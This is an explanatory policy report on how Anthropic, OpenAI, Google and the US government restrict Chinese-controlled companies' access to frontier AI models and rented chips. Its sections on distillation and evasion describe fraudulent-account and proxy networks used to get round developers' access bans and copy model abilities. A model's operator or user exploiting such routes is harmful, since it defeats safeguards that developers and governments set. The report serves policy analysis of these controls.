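# Company Bans and Government Rules on Chinese Access to US Frontier AI

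## Who sells access to frontier AI, and where it can be refused

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Three US developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models on public sale and offer them over the internet to businesses in most of the world. Chinese technology groups want to use these models, and several, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, also train competing models. However, some US developers refuse Chinese customers under their terms of sale, and the US government limits exports of the advanced chips that AI systems run on.

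Some people think a developer can and should refuse Chinese customers on its own. Others think only a government rule that binds every seller will stop a refused customer from buying elsewhere. Critics of both restrictions think the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. The customers at issue are Chinese-controlled entities, meaning companies headquartered in China or majority-owned from there, wherever they operate. Much of the argument depends on which sellers can turn such a customer away and what they know about it when it asks for access.

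### Model access and compute access

Training a model produces its weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how the model responds. The leading US developers keep the weights of their best models on servers under their control and sell only the use of the models, which is called model access. A customer can type into an app, connect its own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, or buy through a cloud company's marketplace. In each case, the prompt goes to the server and an answer comes back, while the weights stay on the server.

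Compute access is the remote use of rented chips. The customer brings its own data and software, so it can train a model from scratch or run any model whose weights it already holds. This business is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Companies that offer it often sell models as well. In this report, "cloud host" means any company that rents out computing power, resells other developers' models, or does both.

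A company may want access to both US models and computing power for the same project. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, of using false accounts to collect millions of answers from Anthropic's model Claude. Moonshot also depends on computing power outside China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. Moonshot could lose Claude without losing the chips, or the reverse, because contracts between companies decide nearly all model access, while export controls on chips have begun to decide access to computing power.

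### One customer, five routes

A software company registered in Singapore but wholly owned by a technology group in Hangzhou can sign contracts that its parent cannot. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* explains that US export controls work by named entities and named places. Mainland China is a restricted place and Singapore is not, and the subsidiary is on paper a Singaporean business.

Suppose the subsidiary first applies to Anthropic for an API account. Anthropic both develops and sells the model, so it alone decides whether to grant access. Its *Commercial Terms* allow use only in line with its Supported Regions Policy, which lists the countries and regions it serves. When the policy covered only location, a Singapore company could qualify. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed that gap on paper with an ownership test. The test excludes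 any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, which includes the subsidiary. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the groups whose foreign divisions lost access.

The ownership test is hard to apply because an API request doesn't show who owns the customer. At sign-up, Anthropic has only what the applicant declares. Later it can examine payment methods, network addresses and the data attached to each request. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes using such evidence to link some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek, but those accounts were already in heavy use. Anthropic can easily look up and refuse a subsidiary that gives its real name, but one that signs up under another name may go unnoticed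 for some time.

The subsidiary could instead try to buy Claude through a cloud marketplace. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists the Claude models as "sold by Anthropic", and the buyer accepts a contract with Anthropic. That contract incorporates the Supported Regions Policy, requires the buyer to cooperate when Anthropic asks to verify its identity, and lets Anthropic suspend a buyer who breaks the rules. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reported that this ownership-based ban also covers organizations that reach Claude through cloud services.

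However, AWS runs the sign-up and collects little information. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) describes a change that switches on Bedrock models by default, though new customers must submit a form before using Anthropic's. AWS's *Request access to models* lists the form's fields: company name, website, industry, intended users and intended use. There is no field for the owner or the parent's headquarters. Access follows immediately after submission, one submission can cover every account in a corporate group's AWS organization, and one of the technical entry points to the models requires no form. Our subsidiary could answer every question truthfully and be using Claude minutes later, in breach of a contract it accepted by using the model.

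Marketplaces also differ in who the seller is. AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock, so buyers of those models contract with AWS. Terms also vary by host and over time. The terms Anthropic (2024) set for Claude on Google's cloud limited use to supported countries and barred customers from training competing models.

If Anthropic refuses the subsidiary, the subsidiary may still get access through a reseller, which buys it in its own name and passes it on. Continuing to use the same seller this way, or under a false identity, is evasion. Anthropic's terms for Bedrock forbid resale without its approval but let a customer build Claude into a product for its own users, and the two can look alike from the outside. Anthropic and the cloud host see only the reseller's accounts. The reseller knows its customer but has a commercial reason to ask few questions. Anthropic describes proxy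 services that spread traffic across its API and several cloud platforms and replace each banned account with a new one. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its Chinese clients' requests with unrelated traffic.

Displacement occurs when a refused customer moves to another seller that will serve it. OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they supply AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*, a July 2026 summary of *Financial Times* reporting. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of companies that Washington accuses of links to the Chinese military, but the sales are legal and neither side needs to hide them. OpenAI does not permit direct use from inside China, but it authorizes certain Chinese-owned companies in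 countries where it believes it can apply safeguards and monitor for misuse.

A seller with that policy can still refuse a customer for its conduct. OpenAI suspended API access for Alibaba-affiliated users in June 2026 after it detected suspected copying of its models' abilities. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*, OpenAI disclosed this only after the *Financial Times* contacted it. Google's terms also forbid such copying, and Google told the newspaper that sophisticated actors can get around geographical limits.

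Finally, the subsidiary could give up on US models and rent US chips, for instance in a Malaysian data center, to train or run its own model. AI developers have no say in this transaction, but the cloud host can refuse it, and the company that sells the host its chips can refuse to supply them. The host knows who pays and how much capacity the customer uses, but may know very little about what the customer does with it. An advisory opinion by BIS (2009), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, repeats one company's statement that a cloud provider does not see the application its customer runs. Counting chips is therefore more practical than judging how they are used, and the US rule of November 2026 takes this approach. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000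 units of total processing performance (TPP), the government's measure of computing power, supplied to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The threshold therefore applies to a Chinese company's subsidiary even if it is registered in Singapore.

### Distillation and replication cost

Customers with access to a frontier model can use it to improve their own models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts in areas where its own model is weak, then trains its model to produce similar answers. It can also have the stronger model write practice tasks or grade the weaker model's attempts. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model reduces the money, computing power and time needed to match a capability the competitor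 has already shown. Refusing to sell a rival access might therefore slow its research.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary business customer might also send a prompt asking for careful data analysis, so the sign of distillation was tens of thousands of near-identical prompts across coordinated accounts. Anthropic maintains that the three companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from US models. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much money or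 time the companies saved. Anthropic also says that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. If so, access to US models reduces the companies' need for compute but does not eliminate it.

### Export licenses and the cloud

An export license is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a particular use. Most US exports don't need one. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whether an export needs a license depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The exporter must work out whether a license is required and obtain it before shipping. The rules still apply to many items after they leave the US, so a later sale from one foreign country to another can also need a license.

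All this assumes that something is exported, and for most of two decades BIS held that renting out computers exports nothing. In January 2009, BIS answered a company's 2008 question about how the EAR applied to cloud computing. It said that a provider of computing capacity does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user, so the service falls outside the EAR. The provider therefore did not need to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS added that a provider does export any controlled software or non-public technical manuals it sends the customer, and that it may not knowingly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Knowing includes being aware of a high probability that the service is assisting such work.

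BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning from computing power to software that customers use on a server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, because the foreign user sends data to a US server and receives processed data back. Using a hosted AI model is closely similar, since the user sends a prompt and receives an answer while the weights stay on the server. But the opinion dealt with encryption products, and BIS left open the possibility that such an exchange might export technology, so the opinion supports an analogy but does not settle the case of AI models.

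After chips became the main object of control, a company in Hangzhou needed a license to import an advanced US chip but could rent the same chip by the hour in a third country, because BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports. Scott Wise and two colleagues at the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in January 2026 that this was still BIS's position and that cloud companies had built their compliance systems on it. The November 2026 rule requires a license for the chips when the supplier knows they will go to a data center serving Chinese-headquartered groups above the threshold. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that this materially narrows the exemption for cloud services without entirely overturning it.

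### The coordination problem

A developer that refuses a Chinese-controlled customer is certain to lose that customer's revenue. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic executive acknowledged that some of the company's business would probably go to competitors. The customer loses much less if a rival developer, a cloud host or a reseller will serve it. Each seller therefore has a reason to keep selling to these customers as long as the others do, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.

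Companies and the US government have responded with these measures, among others:

- January 2024: the Commerce Department proposes a customer identification rule, which would make US sellers of IaaS verify who their foreign customers are.
- Mid-2024: OpenAI blocks the use of its API from China.
- September 2025: Anthropic adopts its ownership test.
- June 2026: a US export control directive leads Anthropic to withdraw two models, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes.
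- November 2026: BIS (2026) issues its rule on remote compute, in force from November 19.

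## The view that companies can and should refuse on their own

Anthropic has made the clearest public case that a developer should turn away Chinese-controlled customers before any law requires it. When it adopted its ownership test in September 2025, it wrote that responsible AI companies "can and should take decisive action" in support of US and allied interests. Anthropic also called for strong export controls in the same announcement, so it does not treat its refusals as a replacement for government rules. OpenAI also refuses some customers without a government order, but it considers only their location, while Anthropic considers both their location and who owns them.

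### Anthropic's ownership test

Anthropic's September 2025 policy excludes any organization whose ownership structure subjects it to control from a place where Anthropic does not sell, regardless of where the organization operates. Majority ownership, direct or indirect, is one example of such control, so a company with less than 50 percent ownership from such a place isn't automatically acceptable. Anthropic could refuse a customer with a 40 percent Chinese shareholder if it judged that the shareholder controlled the company. The announcement includes no method for making that judgment, so the ownership percentage is the only part of the test that customers can apply to themselves.

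Anthropic mainly argues that companies under Chinese control can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they would find these demands hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff want. On this view, being based in Singapore does little to protect a subsidiary, since its parent in Hangzhou can pass the demand on. Anthropic fears that such subsidiaries would use Claude to build products that end up serving the Chinese military and intelligence services, and that they would distill Claude to improve their own models and compete with companies in the US and allied countries.

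The military concern has some outside support. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that a wide array of companies help the Chinese army adopt advanced technology, for uses ranging from underwater drone design to combat decisions. This supports the claim that commercial technology reaches the army, but it doesn't show that any of these companies used Claude.

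The terms became more explicit in an updated version that took effect on November 12, 2026. Sputnik's *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency, says the update bars every organization registered or headquartered outside the listed countries and all its staff, wherever they are. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes the same two conditions: people and businesses in unsupported areas are ineligible, and so are overseas companies controlled from those areas. Anthropic may also ask for identity documents when it sees access from an unsupported area or unauthorized resale.

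### What the policy cost Anthropic

An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* in September 2025 that the ownership test would reduce the company's revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. Neither RTÉ nor Semafor states what period this figure covers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the amount at several hundred million dollars in a February 2026 statement, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic cuts off CCP-linked firms from Claude AI*. Amodei said the Pentagon had designated some of the excluded companies as Chinese military companies.

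Both figures come from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company has the customer records needed to check them. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who worked for 15 years at international firms in China, told AFP that the immediate commercial effect might be modest because US providers already faced barriers in the Chinese market and the relevant groups had been choosing their own locally developed AI. In the same week, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. A loss of $200 million, for example, would equal about 1.5 percent of the money raised. The policy cost more than most corporate policies on ethics or security, but Anthropic could easily afford it.

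### Working out who owns a customer

In a hypothetical case, a company called Lantern makes freight-scheduling software in Singapore and wants to use Claude. Harbour, a Singaporean holding company, owns 80 percent of Lantern, and Lantern's founders own the other 20 percent. A technology group in Hangzhou owns 75 percent of Harbour, and a Japanese pension fund owns the other 25 percent.

None of Lantern's direct shareholders is Chinese. Anthropic would multiply the holdings along the chain to find the Hangzhou group's indirect stake: 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Because 60 percent is above 50 percent, the test excludes Lantern.

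Now suppose the Hangzhou group sells some of its Harbour shares to the pension fund and keeps 60 percent. Its indirect stake in Lantern falls to 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, so Lantern passes if stakes are multiplied. Yet the Hangzhou group can still outvote the pension fund at Harbour, and Harbour can still outvote the founders at Lantern. Another method accounts for this by crediting a majority owner with everything its subsidiary owns, which gives the Hangzhou group all of Harbour's 80 percent. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify either method. The control clause would justify a refusal under both, because the sale has not changed who can give Lantern orders.

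| Who owns Lantern | Chinese stake by multiplication | Chinese stake by following majorities | Does the 50 percent clause exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou group holds 75% of Harbour, which holds 80% of Lantern | 60% | 80% | Yes |
| Hangzhou group holds 60% of Harbour, which holds 80% of Lantern | 48% | 80% | Depends on the method |
| Two unrelated Chinese groups hold 30% each | 30% each | 30% each | Only if Anthropic adds their stakes together |
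| Hangzhou group holds 40%, and dozens of passive funds hold the rest | 40% | 40% | No |

The last row shows minority control. If the funds rarely vote, a shareholder with 40 percent can win most decisions. It can also gain control through special shares with extra votes or a contractual right to appoint most of the directors. A lender or sole supplier may have as much influence as a majority owner without holding any shares. The 50 percent clause covers none of these arrangements. The control clause might not cover the lender either, because it refers to control through ownership structures.

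The 50 percent clause counts stakes held by *companies* headquartered in unsupported regions. If someone living in Hangzhou personally owned all of Lantern, the clause would not clearly apply, although that person would face the same legal pressure that worries Anthropic. A Chinese group could also move its headquarters to Singapore and keep its engineers in Hangzhou. If Sputnik's description is right, the November 2026 terms partly address this move, because a group still registered in China would remain ineligible.

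The test can also exclude companies that pose little danger. In the first row, Lantern schedules freight and may have no contact with the Chinese military, and the Hangzhou group may have bought its shares purely as an investment. Anthropic would still refuse Lantern. A fixed percentage is easy to state and hard to dispute, but it excludes some harmless companies and misses some that a Chinese shareholder runs in practice. To apply it properly, Anthropic would need Harbour's shareholder register as well as Lantern's, and would have to check again whenever ownership changed.

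### OpenAI's location test

As of June 2026, OpenAI's published list of countries and territories where it supports its API includes Singapore but not mainland China or Hong Kong. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend an account for using its services, or offering them, outside the listed places. The page has no condition about who owns a customer or where its parent company is located.

For some time OpenAI did little to enforce the list against software developers in China, who could use its models through the API even though ChatGPT was unavailable there. Chen's *Tech war* reports that in June 2024 OpenAI told developers it would take further steps to block unsupported places, including mainland China and Hong Kong. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reportedly Moving to Block Chinese Access to AI Tools* describes this as enforcement of an existing policy. The block began in July. According to GZERO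 Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*, no US or Chinese government action forced the decision, and OpenAI gave no specific reason for it. OpenAI therefore acted on its own more than a year before Anthropic introduced its ownership test, though on narrower grounds.

OpenAI appears not to have adopted an ownership test of its own by late 2026. In July 2026 it rejected the principle behind Anthropic's test, telling the *Financial Times* that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access" (quoted in The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*, 2026). There is no sign that it has changed its position since. Its standard services agreement from 2025 also lets a customer's affiliates, which normally means companies under the same ownership, use the customer's account, and makes the customer liable for what they do. The contract thus deals with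 corporate groups mainly by assigning responsibility for misuse.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will serve a company in Shanghai, or a German manufacturer's office there. Their policies differ on Chinese-controlled companies in countries that both developers support. Anthropic excludes a Chinese company's majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore from the start, whatever the subsidiary plans to do with Claude. OpenAI may accept the subsidiary and suspend it later for misuse, as it did with Alibaba-affiliated users.

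The lists of supported countries also differ. Sputnik reports that Anthropic does not support Afghanistan, Myanmar or Yemen, but all three are on OpenAI's list.

These differences stem from a disagreement about what a developer can learn by watching a customer. OpenAI's approach works if misuse shows up in the prompts or the pattern of use. Anthropic is partly concerned about what happens afterwards. A subsidiary could use Claude to write ordinary logistics software, with nothing suspicious in the prompts, and its parent could give the software to the army a year later. An ownership test is crude, but it makes sense for that kind of risk. A seller has a fair chance of noticing distillation, however, because it requires a large volume of requests.

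### The case for moving first

A company can act quickly. Anthropic announced its policy on September 4, 2025 and applied it immediately, as Hughes (2025) reported in *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups*. In 2024, OpenAI blocked access a few weeks after sending notices. BIS, by comparison, introduced its rule on remote compute almost 18 years after its 2009 opinion on cloud computing. Agencies need legal authority for a rule and usually have to write definitions that will hold up in court. Alibaba, for instance, is challenging its place on the Pentagon's 1260H list as "arbitrary and capricious".

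A developer has more freedom because it can rely on its contract. Anthropic's terms let it suspend a customer without notice if it reasonably believes the customer is based in an unsupported region, according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Terms*, so it doesn't have to prove a crime. *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* notes that the usual ways around the ban break Anthropic's terms without breaking US or Chinese law. Until the law changes, a private contract may be the only rule that applies to them.

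Developers also have the best view of how customers use their models, because they hold the account records and can compare thousands of accounts for signs of coordination. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that in June 2026 Anthropic told Congress it believed Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. Alibaba did not comment. Only Anthropic could have assembled this evidence, because its rivals see only their own traffic. Seeing the traffic helps a developer end abuse and document it for others, but it doesn't guarantee early detection. Anthropic had already answered those 28.8 million requests by the time it told Congress.

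Refusal also has more effect while the developer is ahead. If Claude is clearly the best model for some task, a refused customer has to use a worse one, even if every other seller is willing to serve it. If a rival releases an equally good model three months later, the customer has lost three months of access to the better model, though the second-best model may have made up for part of that loss. A developer in the lead can impose this delay without anyone's cooperation, but it loses most of this power once a rival catches up.

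This delay matters more when the refused model is much better than the alternatives, including Chinese ones. The Decoder argued in 2025 that Anthropic's policy might have a real effect in China only once training runs on advanced US chips became much larger than Chinese hardware allowed. Until then, it expected Chinese companies to keep relying on models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Cook's remark about groups choosing local technology fits this view. The argument from leadership is therefore much stronger for withholding a new and distinctly better model than for withholding an older one that many sellers can match.

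Advocates of acting alone also hope to set a precedent and influence lawmakers. Cook called Anthropic's policy the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company and expected people to ask whether others should follow. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reports that Anthropic presented the lost revenue as a sacrifice that would draw attention to the risks and help it press for stronger public policy.

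Ten months later, Anthropic's largest rivals, OpenAI and Google, were still selling to Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese groups. But Anthropic's position did gain support among policy experts. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that companies based in China should not have access to the most advanced models from any country. The US rule of November 2026 also treats a subsidiary according to where its ultimate parent is headquartered, much as Anthropic's test does. The similarity may be a coincidence, since export control officials had their own reasons to worry about overseas subsidiaries, and the rule covers chips, not models.

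### Sharing signs of abuse

Developers can make their separate refusals more effective by sharing what they observe. The main channel for this is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. Its first members were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The membership includes the three largest US cloud hosts as well as the leading developers.

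In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement under which member companies share information about threats to frontier models. Only members receive this information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of it, one of which is vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Before the agreement, the Forum had tried out briefings on its members' published findings, including OpenAI's reports on malicious users, and had helped notify researchers at the other companies.

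OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later began using the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. Sharing information helps because, when Anthropic closes a network of false accounts, the network's operators can take the same prompts and payment methods to OpenAI. If Anthropic passes on the signs it found, OpenAI can look for them in its own records without waiting for the damage to build up.

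This kind of sharing helps against customers who hide their identity or break the rules. It does nothing about a Singapore subsidiary that applies to OpenAI under its own name and uses the models as agreed, because OpenAI doesn't regard that customer as a problem. It also doesn't reach small resellers, which are outside the Forum.

### Contract terms for cloud hosts and resellers

A developer that sells its model through other companies can try to pass its restrictions on to them. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* extend the Supported Regions Policy to the customer's own users, so a company that builds Claude into its product must apply the policy to the people it serves. The restriction reaches ordinary resellers as well as cloud marketplaces. A version of Anthropic's terms published by Carahsoft, which resells software to US public agencies, links to the list of supported countries.

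These clauses give Anthropic the right to cut off a barred customer who comes through a host. They don't by themselves require anyone to check who the customer is, and the AWS sign-up form has no question about owners. A stronger contract could require the host to ask who owns each customer, verify the answer for large accounts, and suspend an account at Anthropic's request. The host would lose some sales and need staff for the checks.

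Whether a developer can win such terms depends on its bargaining power. Hosts want to offer the best models, which helps a leading developer. But Anthropic also depends on its hosts, and one of them, Amazon, is a major investor in it. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* reports that in 2024 Microsoft, OpenAI's closest partner, continued to offer OpenAI's models to customers in Hong Kong through its Azure cloud service, even though OpenAI did not support use of its own API there.

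### What antitrust law allows

When one developer refuses customers, they turn to its rivals. Developers could address this by agreeing on a common policy, but US antitrust law makes that risky. A company acting alone may generally choose its own customers, a principle the Supreme Court recognized in its 1919 Colgate decision, so Anthropic took little antitrust risk when it adopted the ownership test by itself. But the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to turn away Chinese-controlled customers, they would be organizing a group boycott. Courts have condemned some boycotts outright and judged others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

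Courts have been reluctant to let competitors decide for themselves that the public is better off with less competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the Court would not accept public safety as a justification for the ban. If AI developers agreed on a boycott and defended it on national security grounds, courts could reject that defense for similar reasons.

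Whether the Sherman Act applies may depend partly on where the customers are. A 1982 law takes much export trade outside the Act unless the conduct has a direct and substantial effect on commerce within the US or on US exporters. An agreement limited to subsidiaries in Singapore might be exempt, but one that also covered Chinese-owned companies in California probably would not be. US resellers that lost business could complain in either case. It is uncertain how a court would rule on such an agreement between AI developers.

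Information sharing is easier to defend because each company still decides for itself whom to serve. A description of an attack gives competitors little help in coordinating their sales. Sharing customers' names is harder to defend, particularly if every company then drops the same customer. The Slop's *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that uncertainty about existing antitrust guidance has limited the developers' cooperation and that they would benefit from clearer government direction. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing center, partly to address distillation.

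Developers can legally copy one another's policies, as long as each decides for itself. They may also lobby Congress together for a rule that would bind them all. Voluntary action can therefore spread by example or through shared warnings about abuse, but an agreement on whom to refuse would probably need some form of government approval to be legally safe.

### Whether the policies are self-interested

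Critics can reasonably ask whether developers are protecting national security or their own market. One concern stated in Anthropic's announcement is that Chinese companies will use Claude to compete with US and allied technology companies. US authorities estimate that distillation costs American AI developers billions of dollars in lost revenue each year, according to The Decoder. If that estimate is roughly correct, giving up a few hundred million dollars in sales to make distillation harder could be a sound business decision. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Amodei has long argued for technology sanctions on China. Such sanctions would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

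Part of this charge has a good reply, because protection against competitors hardly explains all the sales Anthropic's test gives up. The test excludes Lantern, which only schedules freight, and every majority Chinese-owned bank or retailer that would have paid for Claude and never trained a model. A developer that cared only about copying could refuse the companies that train competing models and sell to everyone else, or it could follow OpenAI and wait for signs of distillation.

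The policy also works against Anthropic's interest in growth. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their most advanced models. Every US developer, including those that take the customers Anthropic turned away, shares any security benefit the refusals produce.

Anthropic may still have acted partly out of self-interest. A reputation for caution about China may help it with officials in Washington, and Amodei publicly cited the lost revenue within six months. OpenAI has a financial interest too, since its more permissive policy lets it keep paying customers. For judging whether the refusals are good policy, the companies' motives matter mostly as a reason to be careful with their own evidence.

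## The view that only a rule binding every seller will work

Supporters of a government rule mostly share Anthropic's reasons for turning away Chinese-controlled customers, but they doubt how much one company can achieve while others keep selling. Anthropic has the same doubt. When it described the distillation campaigns of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026, it wrote that "no company can solve this alone" and called for a joint response from AI developers, cloud companies and policymakers. The case for a rule depends on what a refused customer can get elsewhere and whether the remaining sellers have any reason to stop serving that customer.

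### The follower's cheapest route

A follower is a company trying to match a capability that a leading developer has already shown. It can distill the leader's model or a rival's, buying access directly or through a cloud host or a reseller. It can also do the research itself, without any US model. Each route has a replication cost, which includes money, computing power, time and the risk of losing an account halfway through. A sensible follower takes the cheapest route, so its replication cost C is:

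C = min(developer, rival, host, reseller, own work)

"Min" means the smallest of the five numbers. A refusal removes one of them, and C rises only if that number was the smallest.

In an invented example, a Chinese developer wants to match a new coding ability. Doing so costs $10 million with the leading developer's model, $12 million with a rival's, $13 million through a cloud host that doesn't ask who owns its customers, $18 million through a reseller, and $80 million on its own.

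| Who refuses | Cheapest route left | Replication cost (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leading developer | $10 million |
| Rival only | Leading developer | $10 million |
| Leading developer only | Rival | $12 million |
| Leading developer and rival | Cloud host | $13 million |
| Leading developer, rival and host | Reseller | $18 million |
| All four sellers | Own work | $80 million |

When the leading developer gives up its sales, the follower loses only $2 million. A second developer's refusal adds $1 million to that loss. Refusal by every seller adds $70 million, of which $62 million comes when the last seller joins. Supporters want a rule that covers every seller mainly because a rule with one large gap may have little more effect than no rule.

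Because of evasion, a refusal usually makes a route harder to use without closing it. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, quotes Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, as saying the company was closing accounts linked to distillation "on the order of millions of accounts per week". A legal ban would also leave some evasion, but it would be worth having if it made the easiest remaining route much harder to use.

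### Why each seller keeps selling

Suppose two developers, A and B, have models that are about equally good. The figures are again invented, in millions of dollars a year. Each developer earns 100 from Chinese-controlled customers when both serve them. If one refuses, the other picks up 60 of the lost business, and the rest goes to Chinese models or disappears. Refusal also has a security benefit, which both developers share even if only one refuses. This might mean slower copying of their models and less chance that an adversary uses them. The benefit is worth 10 to each developer if only one refuses, and 130 to each if both do.

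| | B serves | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A serves** | A gets 100, B gets 100 | A gets 170, B gets 10 |
| **A refuses** | A gets 10, B gets 170 | A gets 130, B gets 130 |

If B serves, A gets 100 by serving and 10 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 170 by serving and 130 by refusing. A therefore does better by serving, whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both serve and get 100 each, although each would get 130 if both refused.

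The result depends on the numbers. Let r be a developer's revenue from these customers, g the business it gains when its rival refuses, s₁ the benefit to each developer when one refuses, and s₂ the benefit to each when both do. Then:

- If the rival serves, refusing is a losing move when r > s₁. Here, 100 > 10.
- If the rival refuses, refusing is a losing move when r + g + s₁ > s₂. Here, 100 + 60 + 10 > 130.

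A law can change the choice by penalizing any developer that serves these customers. Its effect on a developer depends on the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

| Expected penalty for serving | Best choice if the rival serves | Best choice if the rival refuses | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Serve (100 against 10) | Serve (170 against 130) | Both serve |
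| 50 | Serve (50 against 10) | Refuse (130 against 120) | Each copies the other |
| 100 | Refuse (10 against 0) | Refuse (130 against 70) | Both refuse |

A developer will refuse to serve Chinese customers, whatever its rival does, only if the expected penalty exceeds $90 million. If the government catches one violation in four, the fine has to exceed $360 million. A smaller penalty may work if each developer trusts the other to obey, but it can also leave both serving those customers. With the larger penalty, both refuse, so neither is fined and each gets $130 million. A developer could therefore sensibly lobby for a law that would fine it for serving Chinese customers.

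If A has already refused to sell on its own, B is getting 170 and would drop to 130 under the law, so A's refusal has given B a reason to oppose the rule A wants. OpenAI and Google are in a position like B's, since they sell to Singapore subsidiaries that Anthropic turns away. Their sales don't prove that they are acting for this reason, though, because OpenAI also objects to the ownership test on principle.

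The shared benefit of 130 is also a generous guess, because most of the benefit of keeping AI out of a foreign army goes to the public rather than to developers. If each developer got 40 when both refused, both would prefer to go on serving, and there would be no coordination problem. The government might still want a rule, as it does for pollution, because the sellers' customers could harm people who have no part in the sale.

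### Who is asking for a rule

Congress has so far paid more attention to compute access than to model access. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that customers use over the internet. The Office of Congressman Mike Lawler's *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026) quotes his argument that "our export controls are only as strong as the weakest link". The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), arguing that controls on physical chips are not enough by themselves. The group wants a ban on remote access backed by customer checks and clear enforcement powers.

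The Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, described two loopholes in May 2026. Chinese companies could legally lease computing power from clouds in the US and from clouds in third countries. If both options cost about the same, closing only one would achieve little because companies could switch to the other.

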